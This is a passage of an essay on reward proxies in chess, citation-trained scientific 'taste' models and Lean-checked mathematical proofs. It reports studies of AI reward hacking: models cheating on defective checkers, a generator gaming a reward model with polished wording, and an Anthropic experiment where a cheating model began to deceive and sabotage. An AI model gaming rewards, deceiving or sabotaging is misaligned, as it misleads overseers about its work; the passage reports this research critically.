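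The simulator's one small departure from chess was to declare a draw when a game exceeded a maximum length. A losing side could in principle have gained from stalling, which has nothing to do with good chess. Even when a game has complete written rules, designers have to check that the rules they add don't let a player gain without playing well.

AlphaZero also learned much of what human players had already worked out, without ever seeing a human game. It discovered each of the twelve most popular human openings and played them frequently. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many human chess concepts correspond closely to patterns in its network.

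### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A chess program could beat everyone through sheer calculation, and players could still have nothing to learn from it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether AlphaZero's play contained new ideas that people could learn.

Before choosing a move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation it preferred in a position and compared it with some that it rated lower. At each step they recorded the activity inside its network as a list of numbers, called z⁺ for the preferred continuation and z⁻ for a worse one. They then searched for a list of weights, v, that satisfied

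v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. The product v · z measures how strongly an idea is present, so v represents something that AlphaZero's plan contains more of than the alternatives do. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They also kept the total size of the weights as small as possible, which sets many of them to zero and removes irrelevant detail.

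The researchers tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each candidate idea. This version seldom chose the same moves as the final version in the relevant positions. An idea passed if studying examples of it helped the earlier version in new positions, and 97.6% of the candidates failed. The researchers then discarded 27.1% of the remaining ideas because they could reconstruct those ideas at least as well from human games as from AlphaZero's.

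Four grandmasters took part in the study. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of it, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first looked for the best move in 12 or 16 positions, four for each idea. They next studied AlphaZero's continuations for those positions, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same ideas. The researchers never labeled the ideas, so the grandmasters had to learn from examples, as MacIntyre thinks newcomers to chess do.

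All four grandmasters improved after studying the ideas. Out of 12 questions each, one went from 0 to 5 correct answers, another from 4 to 7, and a third from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. The grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 ideas tested, the same on three and worse on two.

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere to provoke a pawn move, planning to retreat it to the grandmaster's square afterward. The pawn move weakened the black king's position, so White could give up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together, and still come out ahead. The grandmaster called the provocation "clever."

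Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept. It had only four participants and no comparison group, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, although players at their level routinely do that already. Still, their comments would be hard to explain if AlphaZero had learned only to collect points.

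### Whether the reward requires good play

The child's bonus and AlphaZero's score both depended on winning, but the child could also win by moving a piece when nobody was looking. AlphaZero could win only by playing legal moves that beat a capable opponent. This suggests testing any reward by asking whether a system could obtain it without doing the activity well.

AlphaZero and a language model differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to establish this. Better evidence comes from giving the same language models different tasks. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), baseline cheating rates ranged from 2.5% to 77.5% on nine problems with defects, and the rate was close to zero on nine others with correct checkers. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) reports that no agent gamed the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, but that its automated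 check flagged most runs on another benchmark.

Even with every shortcut closed, the activity has to be rich enough that a better score keeps requiring more of the relevant skill. Tic-tac-toe is too simple for this. A program confined to legal moves would soon learn never to lose, but it would have learned nothing that MacIntyre counts as a practice. Chess meets both conditions unusually well, and proof checkers may make mathematics similar. Sales work fails the first condition, because no simulator can make it impossible to record an invalid sale.

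Where designers can't remove a shortcut, they can try to stop a model from taking it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the trick available in each setting. Gaming fell almost to zero in the sales setting but less in the coding ones. The researchers point out that designers of real products won't know every trick in advance. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a more general reminder to produce valid results lowered a cheating rate of over 50% by only about 6 percentage points.

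Warnings against cheating can even backfire during training if cheating is still rewarded. In an Anthropic experiment described in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive and sabotage. Strict warnings against cheating made the deception and sabotage worse, while telling the model that the shortcuts were allowed greatly reduced them. Where designers have the choice, a reward that can't be obtained by cheating seems much safer than one that relies on the system's restraint.

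### Is winning internal to chess?

Winning at chess passes one of MacIntyre's tests for an internal good. Nobody can explain checkmate without describing the game, or achieve it by succeeding at something else, such as banking. But a win belongs to one player and requires another to lose, which is characteristic of external goods. MacIntyre also distinguishes winning on a particular occasion from excelling, and a player can win a dull game because the opponent blunders or lose an excellent one.

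Winning is probably best understood as the aim that the rules of chess set, and strategic imagination as one of the goods that players find in pursuing that aim. The two are closely connected because strategic imagination is about how to win. But a single win is only a proxy for strategic imagination, and how accurate a proxy it is depends on the opponent.

Among people, winning can be a poor proxy for good play even when nobody cheats. Schut and colleagues observe that a human player in a drawn position may complicate the game in the hope of a mistake, and that one who is ahead may simplify it to save time and energy. These choices can improve the odds against a tired human even if the moves are slightly worse. AlphaZero had less to gain from them because it played an opponent as strong as itself and received the same reward for a slow win as for a quick one. Over millions of games, rewarding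 wins therefore came close to rewarding good play, at least if strength is what makes play good, though someone who values economy might object to AlphaZero's slower wins.

AlphaZero's reward promoted only one of MacIntyre's two kinds of internal good, the excellence of the product, meaning the quality of its play and of the games it produced. The other, the good of a life spent playing chess, had no effect on the score of +1, 0 or −1, which would have been the same if people had given up the game. Schut and colleagues taught some of that excellence of play to grandmasters, but they too scored only the moves. Any sign that the grandmasters gained more than better answers is in their remarks, such as one player's description of a "very nice idea which is hard to spot."

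## Science and the reward for citations

A program can determine who won a chess game, but no quick test can show whether a scientific question was worth asking, even if an experiment can refute the hypothesis. Choosing questions well is a large part of doing good science, and some scientists call this ability taste. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, tried to teach it to language models, using citations as the reward.

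### Training a judge to predict citations

Tong and colleagues define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose research ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and they measure impact in citations. If cₜ(p) is the number of new citations that paper p receives in year t after publication, its impact is the total expected over all future years:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

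where E stands for the expected value. A model judges well if it can tell which of two papers has the higher I(p), and it proposes ideas well if its ideas have a high I(p) on average. On this definition, a popular mistake counts as high-impact work, and anyone who foresaw its popularity showed good taste.

Nobody can observe all future years, so the researchers used the citations that papers had received so far. They started with 2.1 million papers posted through 2024 on arXiv, a free website where scientists share their work, usually before peer review. Raw counts would have misled the model, because older papers have had more time to collect citations and some fields cite more than others. The researchers therefore paired papers from the same specialty and about the same date. They kept a pair only if the more cited paper led by at least 8 citations and that lead was at least 30% of its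 own count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

The judge model, Scientific Judge, reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and predicts which has more citations. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In one example, it compares two papers from July 2025, one on a general algorithm for training language models and one on generating practice data for them. It correctly picks the algorithm paper, partly on the grounds that algorithms stay useful for longer in a field where ways of preparing data keep changing. A scientist might give the same reason for calling that paper more important. But the model also considers "citation momentum," which is only about popularity.

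The main test used 1,000 new pairs of papers with wider gaps in citations. The researchers asked about each pair twice, with the papers in opposite orders, and counted an answer only if it was right both times. Their best judge, built on a fairly small model, scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% with no special training, and beat the trained judge on computer science papers, 87.5% to 83.5%. So a strong general model could predict citations about as well as a smaller model trained for the purpose.

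What the judge learned in training carried over to new cases. On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, later than anything in the training data, its accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. A version trained only on computer science improved from 64.4% to 70.9% on physics. Accuracy also improved by 8 to 12 percentage points when both papers came from the same computer scientist in the same quarter, and when the two papers had closely related topics, so the judge hadn't merely learned to recognize famous laboratories or fashionable subfields.

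Tong and colleagues also tested the judge on two measures other than citations. On the first, the scores that reviewers gave to papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR, its accuracy rose from 76.8% to 88.5%. These pairs were easy because each matched a paper from the top tenth with one from the bottom tenth. Still, the result is fairly good evidence that the judge had learned something about quality, because reviewers were supposed to assess the work itself.

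Accuracy on the other measure, Altmetric's score for online attention, including news stories and social media posts, rose from 78.1% to 86.3%. Tong and colleagues point out that this score measures attention, not scientific quality. A judge that had learned only what makes a paper popular would also have done well on this measure.

### Rewarding ideas by their win rate

The second model, Scientific Thinker, reads the title and abstract of a published paper and proposes a follow-up study, also as a title and abstract. Nobody can cite a study that doesn't exist yet, so Scientific Judge supplies the reward. Scientific Thinker writes a group of G ideas for the same paper, and the judge compares every idea with every other. The reward for idea i is its win rate:

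rᵢ = (1 ÷ (G − 1)) × Σ s(i, j), summed over every other idea j

where s(i, j) is 1 if the judge prefers idea i to idea j, and 0 otherwise. With four ideas there are six comparisons, and an idea that beats two of the other three scores 2/3. Training then makes ideas like it more likely, and makes ideas that score below the group's average less likely.

That average is always 1/2, because every comparison has one winner and one loser. If all four ideas are pointless, the best of them still scores well. The reward can push the model toward better ideas, but it doesn't measure whether any of them is worth a year of someone's work.

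To test whether the ideas had improved, Tong and colleagues had three other language models vote on which idea had more potential impact. For the same 200 papers, the larger Scientific Thinker model beat its untrained version 81.5% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with a judge that had not been trained on citations, the win rate was still 73.0%. So most of the improvement came from training against a language model's judgement of any kind, and learning from citations added 8.5 percentage points. Scientific Thinker also won 54.2% of its contests against the three voting models, though it lost to Gemini 3 Pro more often than it won.

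Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the proposed studies, so the votes may not reflect the studies' real impact. They add that taste may involve more than predicting impact, such as seeing whether an experiment is feasible, and that the judge learned mainly from titles and abstracts. The lack of experiments seems the most serious limit, since an abstract can promise results that the study would not produce.

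### Whether citations record a verdict

Tong and colleagues argue that citations measure more than popularity. They appeal to David Hume, who argued that the joint verdict of qualified judges can establish a standard of taste, and to Immanuel Kant, who described taste as a shared sense by which we consider how others might judge. In their view, citations record such a verdict, which researchers reach over many years by building on some papers and neglecting others.

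This defense is reasonable, within limits. The people who cite a paper have usually published research of their own, so the judges are mostly practitioners, unlike the users who rate a chatbot's answers. Citations also reflect something close to what MacIntyre admired in Turner, who enriched a whole community of painters. If a thousand laboratories adopt a new method, its inventor has probably enriched their work in the same way.

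But Hume expected more of his judges in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757): good sense, delicacy, practice, comparison with other works and freedom from prejudice. A scientist who cites a paper in an introduction may have read only the abstract, or may be trying to please a reviewer. That citation counts as much as one from a scientist whose whole experiment depends on the paper, or from a critic who thinks the paper is wrong.

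Hume also relied on the passage of time, observing that readers in Paris and London still admired Homer two thousand years after readers in Athens and Rome had. The citation counts for the 2025 papers in Tong and colleagues' test date from July 2026, so none of them had more than 19 months to be cited. Tong and colleagues concede that some important papers attract little notice at first. Kant supports their approach even less than Hume does, because the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) asks people to compare their judgements with the possible judgements of others more than with the actual ones, and citation counts reflect only actual judgements.

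Citations can also reflect things that have little to do with quality. Hao, Xu and colleagues found in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (2026) that papers using AI methods in six natural sciences receive 98.7% more citations a year, on average, than other papers. Some of these papers may deserve the extra citations. But training a model to predict citations rewards it for favoring AI methods either way, and training an idea generator on that model's predictions rewards it for proposing them. Pairing papers by field and date doesn't remove this effect, although pairing them by topic probably reduces it.

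Other good work is hardly cited. An experiment that shows a line of research to be a dead end may earn few citations, because colleagues who avoid that line have nothing to publish about it.

Hume tells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste wine from the same barrel. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. The men had good taste whether or not anyone agreed with them. Scientists can sometimes check their judgments in a similar way by doing an experiment, but a model that learns only from other scientists' reactions never makes that check.

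### Learning from one researcher

A citation count also hides disagreement among good scientists. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) study the judgments of individual scientists instead of a whole community. They asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to choose between two research proposals 15 times each, then tried to predict 10 more choices by each researcher.

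The system first scores every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth. These scores are the same for every researcher, but each researcher weights the criteria differently. Suppose proposal A is one point more novel than proposal B, and B is one point more general. The system predicts that a researcher will choose A if they give novelty more weight than generality, and B if they give it less. It can also learn rules for cases that fixed weights don't explain. Two of the seven researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs, so no single ranking of the proposals could have satisfied both.

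Learning these differences from 15 choices was hard. On a scale where 1 is perfect and confident choices count for more, the personalized system scored 0.693, while a general version with no information about the individual researcher scored 0.680. With only 70 test choices, that difference amounts to about one choice. When Fan and colleagues started the same personal training from Tong and colleagues' citation judge, the score was 0.644. The general version, which did better, had learned from a panel of language models with access to later evidence about each proposal, so it wasn't trained on human experts' verdicts either.

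Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, collected far more data from each person. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 ideas on a five-point scale. Three language models, which the study also calls researchers, scored the same ideas from 0 to 100 on qualities such as novelty and feasibility, and each model's rating of an idea was the sum of its scores. For each of the five raters, Gu and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the ratings, then trained a small idea generator to score highly on that reward model. In blind comparisons with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, one PhD researcher preferred the idea from their own generator in 19 of 30 pairs, and the other in 17 of 30. Choosing at random would produce a combined result at least this good about 8% of the time, so the evidence is encouraging but weak.

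The reward models gave a clearer result. The one trained on the first PhD researcher's ratings predicted that researcher's preferences in 76.6% of pairs, and the one trained on the second researcher's ratings did so in 74.7%. Reward models trained on the three language models' ratings predicted the first researcher's preferences in 54% to 67% of pairs and the second's in 46% to 62%. They also worked from somewhat different inputs, and two people are a very small sample. Still, the two researchers apparently shared many standards that the language models didn't, which is a reason to be cautious about Scientific Thinker's results, since only language models judged its ideas.

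Gu and colleagues also show how a model of someone's taste can fail when a generator optimizes it. They worried that the generator would score highly by using polished wording, repackaging literature or claiming experiments that nobody had done. So a second model rewrote each idea in neutral language before scoring, and another deducted points for faults such as unsupported claims and poor feasibility. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the language-model researchers, chose the full system's ideas over those from a version trained without the deductions in 69 of 76 pairs, although both versions had trained on a model of Terra's taste. A version with the deductions but no model of Terra's taste did better against the full system than the version without deductions, winning 25 of 76 pairs instead of 7.

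The reward model was therefore a rather fragile proxy for Terra's taste. Tong and colleagues' formula for rewarding ideas has no comparable deductions. Their generator may have learned some of the same tricks, and the vote by language models might not have revealed them.

Using a practitioner as the judge only partly meets MacIntyre's demand for competence. A quantum researcher has the experience that MacIntyre thinks people need to recognize the goods of quantum research, and a PhD student has at least some of it. But he also expects people to correct their preferences by the standards of the practice. In TIGER's evaluation, researchers choose the idea they prefer, and their choice may reflect good judgement or a fondness for familiar methods. Training a reward model on one person's choices doesn't separate the two. Collecting choices from several practitioners, along with their reasons,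 would help more than finding a more distinguished judge.

The judges in both studies also assessed proposals and not finished research. Even an excellent physicist can be wrong about which experiment will work.

### Understanding as the good of science

If citations are only a proxy, scientists are presumably after something else, most plausibly an understanding of how nature works. Roughly, a person understands why proteins fold if she can explain why a chain takes the shape it does and work out what would happen if part of it changed. This fits MacIntyre's description of an internal good. Nobody can describe this understanding without talking about proteins, or gain it without learning some biology, however rich they are. One scientist's understanding also takes nothing away from another's.

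Scientists can make accurate predictions about something without understanding it. AlphaFold, a program from DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. A biologist can use the shape to plan an experiment without being able to explain how the protein folds into it. A reward for accurate predictions is well suited to producing them, but whether anyone comes to understand folding depends on what people do with the predicted shapes.

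Teachers have found ways to test people's understanding. The Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice physics test from 1992, requires no calculation. One question asks how the forces that a large truck and a small car exert on each other compare in a head-on collision. The forces are equal, but many students who can do the algebra in their textbook answer that the truck exerts more force. The wrong answers are based on common misconceptions, so a student's mistakes are informative too. But a test like this covers well-established physics, while a scientist at the edge of a field is trying to understand something that has no answer key.

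Tests of language models often mix understanding with other abilities. The scientific literacy section of *HiSciBench* (2025) covers factual recall and conceptual understanding in six disciplines but reports a single accuracy score, which a model could raise just by learning more facts. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues more broadly that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the ability itself. For example, a model that does well on mathematics problems gets credit for mathematical reasoning, however it reached the answers.

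New questions would test a language model's understanding better than the physics test for students, because the model was probably trained on that test's questions and many explanations of the answers. Questions that change a familiar situation so that the memorized answer is wrong would be especially useful. Researchers could also follow the chess study in which grandmasters learned from AlphaZero, by giving scientists a model's explanation of some phenomenon and testing whether they then predict new cases more accurately. That would measure the scientists' understanding, which arguably matters most for the practice.

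Either kind of test could become a reward signal, and it would track the good more closely than citations do. It would also be slow and expensive, since someone would have to keep writing new questions or recruiting new scientists. Citation counts already exist for millions of papers, which probably explains much of their appeal.

### More papers, fewer topics

Universities hire and promote scientists partly by their publications and citations, and did so long before models could predict either. Hao and colleagues studied what happened as scientists with these incentives adopted AI. They analyzed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 and used a language model to identify the 310,957 that used AI methods. Most of these methods were older techniques for finding patterns in data, but the study also includes some early work with large language models.

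Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers than those who didn't and received 4.84 times more citations. They also began leading research projects 1.37 years sooner. The advantages in output and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists whose early careers had been similar.

The results for science as a whole were less favorable. To measure the range of topics, the researchers converted each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew batches of AI papers and batches of other papers, then measured the distance from each batch's center to its farthest paper. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for the AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign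 that scientists were concentrating on popular problems without engaging much with each other's work.

The narrowing is modest, and it is a difference between two groups of papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole now covers fewer topics. Hao and colleagues also say they can't fully establish cause and effect. The best explanation they found is that AI methods need data, so scientists use them where data are already plentiful. They acknowledge that more attention to fewer problems can help with replication and practical solutions, but they worry about questions with little data, such as the origins of natural phenomena.

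The results fit MacIntyre's contrast between goods that belong to individuals and goods that benefit everyone in a practice. Scientists who used AI gained citations and early promotion, but their field as a whole may have gained less than those rewards would indicate. Newcomers may also have lost opportunities to learn, since teams that used AI averaged 1.99 junior scientists and other teams averaged 2.89. If AI takes over the work through which people used to become scientists, it could reduce the good of a life in science without lowering anyone's citation count.

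AlphaFold is a partial counterexample. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no known structure before AlphaFold grew by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. Biologists moved toward less-studied proteins, although drug developers had not yet followed. This is consistent with Hao and colleagues' explanation, because AlphaFold supplied data where there had been very little. DeepMind had also trained it to predict shapes accurately, an objective that did not include popularity.

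Language models have since made it much easier to produce papers. ScienceAlert's *'AI Slop' Is Flooding Science Publishing* (2026) describes a study which found that submissions to the journal *Organization Science* have risen dramatically in number and fallen in quality since the release of ChatGPT. The researchers attribute this to AI tools combined with the existing pressure to publish, and conclude that the system is moving toward "more rather than better research." Neth's imaginary department, which floods the journals with variations of one paper, now looks more plausible.

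*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier. These led to nearly 9,000 support requests. Before AI, few people could write papers fast enough to overwhelm arXiv's volunteer moderators, who dealt with those few individually. On October 1, arXiv began limiting every submitter to two papers a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

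According to The Insider (2026), moderators were seeing more thin papers on narrow subjects and more studies split into several parts. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Rejected papers count toward the limit, but a paper with several authors counts only against the one who uploads it. Coauthors can therefore take turns uploading, and most scientists never reached two papers a month anyway, which may be why the limit didn't reduce total submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports about 42,000 submissions in October.

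Avasthi (2026) objects that the number of papers entering the scientific record now depends on how much time moderators have, not on how much science people are doing. She argues that a scientist working with AI agents and an automated laboratory can now go from question to result in days, and that the work is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results.

This is a fair criticism of a rule that ignores quality. A scientist with three good papers has to hold one back until the next month, just like someone with three bad ones. But moderators can't quickly tell good papers from bad, and new papers have no citations to go by. A model such as Scientific Judge could rank the submissions by expected citations within minutes. Authors would then have a reason to write abstracts that the model ranks highly, and many already have an AI system that could help them do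 it.

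## Mathematics and the reward for checked proofs

A new physics paper has no citations yet, and a moderator can't quickly tell whether it deserves any. A mathematical proof can be easier to judge, because a computer can check every step if someone writes the proof in a formal language. Designers can use the result as a reward that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

### How a proof checker supplies a reward

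Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that software can check them. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify that programs worked as intended, and its use soon spread to mathematics. A small section of code, the kernel, checks whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms or from earlier results. Mathematicians also maintain Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems in Lean.

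To make a reward out of this, designers give a model a formal statement S and let it write a proof p:

R(S, p) = 1 if the kernel accepts p as a proof of S, and 0 otherwise

Reinforcement learning then makes the kinds of steps that appear in successful proofs more likely. DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way, and in 2024 AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry together scored at silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The main practical difficulty is that a model that fails every attempt at a hard theorem receives only zeros, so it can't learn which attempt came closest. Designers can start with easier theorems, or divide a hard one into smaller results that the kernel checks separately.

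The arrangement resembles AlphaZero's chess, with rules of inference in place of legal moves. A model can't earn the reward by skipping a hard step, just as AlphaZero couldn't win by moving a rook diagonally. But the rules of chess also define a win, while in mathematics somebody has to write S.

### What a passing proof leaves open

A passing proof certifies that S follows from the axioms, but S may not be what the designers meant. Suppose they want a model to settle Fermat's last theorem, according to which no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. If they forget to write "positive," the statement becomes false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A model rewarded for either proving or disproving the statement can collect the reward with that one line, and the kernel will be right to accept the disproof. Lean's conventions can also give a formula a meaning its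 writer didn't intend. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers.

The checks on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis show how much people can do about such errors. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, which would reveal a great deal about how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof has 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files.

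HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* describes how Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, examined Levent Alpöge's proof. He compiled every file and confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis, and that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms and so hadn't assumed the hypothesis. Two checkers built independently of Lean by other developers also accepted the proof, one in about 28 minutes and the other in just over three. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the checkers ran on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files couldn't affect them. By the next day, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib had certified both the statement and the proof.

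These precautions work well for a famous problem, because experts agreed on the formal statement before anyone had a proof. They would be harder to apply to thousands of new statements written by a model. Such a model could also earn unlimited reward by proving that 1 + 1 = 2, that 1 + 2 = 3, and so on. The kernel gives every correct proof the same score, so whoever chooses the problems has to judge which ones are important.

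Within those limits, the reward is very close to a reward for correct proofs. Unlike most other rewards, it lets only correct work pass however hard a system optimizes for it, unless several independent checkers share a bug.

### The October release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups, that a single unreleased model had produced. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and nearly every result came from one AI agent answering one prompt.

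In *OpenAI Math Collection*, Fortnow (2026) lists the results in theoretical computer science, which include the Unique Games Conjecture. This conjecture implies that, for many problems of finding the best arrangement or schedule, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving problems that most computer scientists expect to have no fast method. Another result is a method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, compared with about n³ for the method students learn. Doubling n therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8 instead of 8.

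People could trust the papers with Lean proofs more than those without. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many of the results but warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." It soon withdrew three manuscripts, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that none of them had a Lean proof. He also points out that nobody has yet found a case in which the new multiplication method is faster in practice. A Lean proof of the n^2.25 bound wouldn't show this, because the bound describes how the work grows as the tables become very large.

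OpenAI's announcement and the reports on Alpöge's proof describe Lean as a check on finished work. They don't establish how much either model had learned from checked proofs during training, so the results are better evidence that Lean is useful for checking proofs than that it is useful for training models.

### The medallists' objection

Mathematicians' alarm began before the October release. On September 8, OpenAI announced that its model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a moving fluid can break down. In this version, an outside force acts on the fluid. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* observes that the 166-page paper contained little of the explanation that mathematicians normally provide. On September 11, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics,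 published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026).

The medallists accept that language models can solve major open problems. They object to companies using those problems as a benchmark, because "solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. In their account, solving a famous problem used to be a certain sign of new insights, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified for years, ideally until a student could learn them from a textbook. Supervisors likewise give students problems mainly to develop their skills.

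Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy fits this history closely. When human mathematicians worked in their ordinary way, solved problems correlated with understanding, because they had to understand a great deal before they could solve anything famous. A model that produces the proof directly doesn't work that way, so the correlation may not hold for it. The medallists fear a worse result, that the mass production of "true/false" statements could destroy the ground in which new ideas grow.

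Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* suggests that AI could reduce the supply of good conjectures, which are already scarce. Mathematicians have replaced old conjectures by inventing new ones while struggling with the old ones. If a model settles a conjecture first, they may never think of the questions that the struggle would have suggested. AI systems might supply good conjectures of their own, but a reward for checked proofs does not specifically encourage this.

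The British mathematician Timothy Gowers, who has a Fields Medal himself, gives a small example of what people learn from failure. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's last theorem for cubes. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences, and so on:

cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125

first differences: 7, 19, 37, 61

second differences: 12, 18, 24

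third differences: 6, 6

The last row is constant, and 6 is 3 × 2 × 1. He found by experiment that nth powers always lead to a constant row of n × (n − 1) × … × 1. This did not prove Fermat's last theorem, so a checker would have scored the attempt 0. But when his teachers reached the topic years later, he understood it much better than he otherwise would have.

### Thurston and Tao on good mathematics

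William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, expressed a similar view in a well-known essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) recounts that Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. One of his examples is the derivative, which a person can think of as the slope of a curve, the speed of a moving point, or the best straight-line approximation to a function near a point. These ideas agree logically, but someone who has all of them can do things that someone with only one cannot.

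Thurston also described the damage he did to a field by proving theorems too quickly. Early in his career he settled many questions about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it, because they heard that Thurston was solving all its open problems. He came to think that his colleagues had wanted understanding more than answers. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more of his time helping others learn his way of thinking.

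Thurston's case is probably the best evidence for the medallists' fear, because it actually happened, and without a computer. It also suggests that the harm depends on how people present and share results. But Thurston was one person in one field and could change his habits, while a model that works through 4,000 problems could have the same effect on many fields at once.

Tao's article *What is Good Mathematics?* (2007) opens with a list of more than twenty qualities that mathematicians admire, such as elegance, usefulness, clear exposition and success with a major problem. A work may excel in one and be poor in another, and no formula combines them. Tao observes that good mathematics of one sort tends to produce good mathematics of other sorts. The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* uses the article in an argument about how AI systems should reason, and quotes his conclusion that the best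 work is "part of a greater mathematical story."

His main example is Szemerédi's theorem, which guarantees that any set containing a fixed positive share of the whole numbers includes evenly spaced sequences, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, of every finite length. Mathematicians went on to prove the theorem in several very different ways, and each proof started a line of research. Tao and Ben Green later drew on that work to show that the prime numbers also contain such sequences of every finite length.

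If Tao is right, the quality of a proof depends partly on what people do with it afterward. No checker can compute this when the proof appears. Designers could count the later theorems that build on it, but that count would have most of the same faults as a citation count.

### What the objection undervalues

A correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extraordinary achievement when judged by the excellence of the product. Mathematicians have published many theorems that assume the hypothesis, and a proof lets them drop that assumption whether or not they follow the proof. Collas goes too far in treating theorems only as the residue of mathematical work and never as its product. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes caring deeply about the answers in a batch of results that OpenAI released in the summer, including one on a question Yuen had spent a couple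 of years on in graduate school.

Gowers declined to sign the statement for a related reason. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), he describes a spectrum from mathematicians who work on problems to gain understanding to those who seek understanding so they can solve problems. He is closer to the second group and doesn't want to tell a large fraction of his colleagues that their temperament is wrong. Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 medallist who also didn't sign, most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026).

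Solving a hard problem is an internal good by MacIntyre's tests, but being first to solve it is closer to an external one, since only one person or team can be first. If a model solves the problem overnight, mathematicians lose that chance. Tsimerman could still work out a proof for himself, as chess players still look for good moves that a computer has already found, though he may not enjoy it as much. Gowers's spectrum therefore corrects the medallists' account of what mathematicians value, but problem-solvers can't take much comfort from it. Tsimerman, too, worries that the field is in jeopardy.

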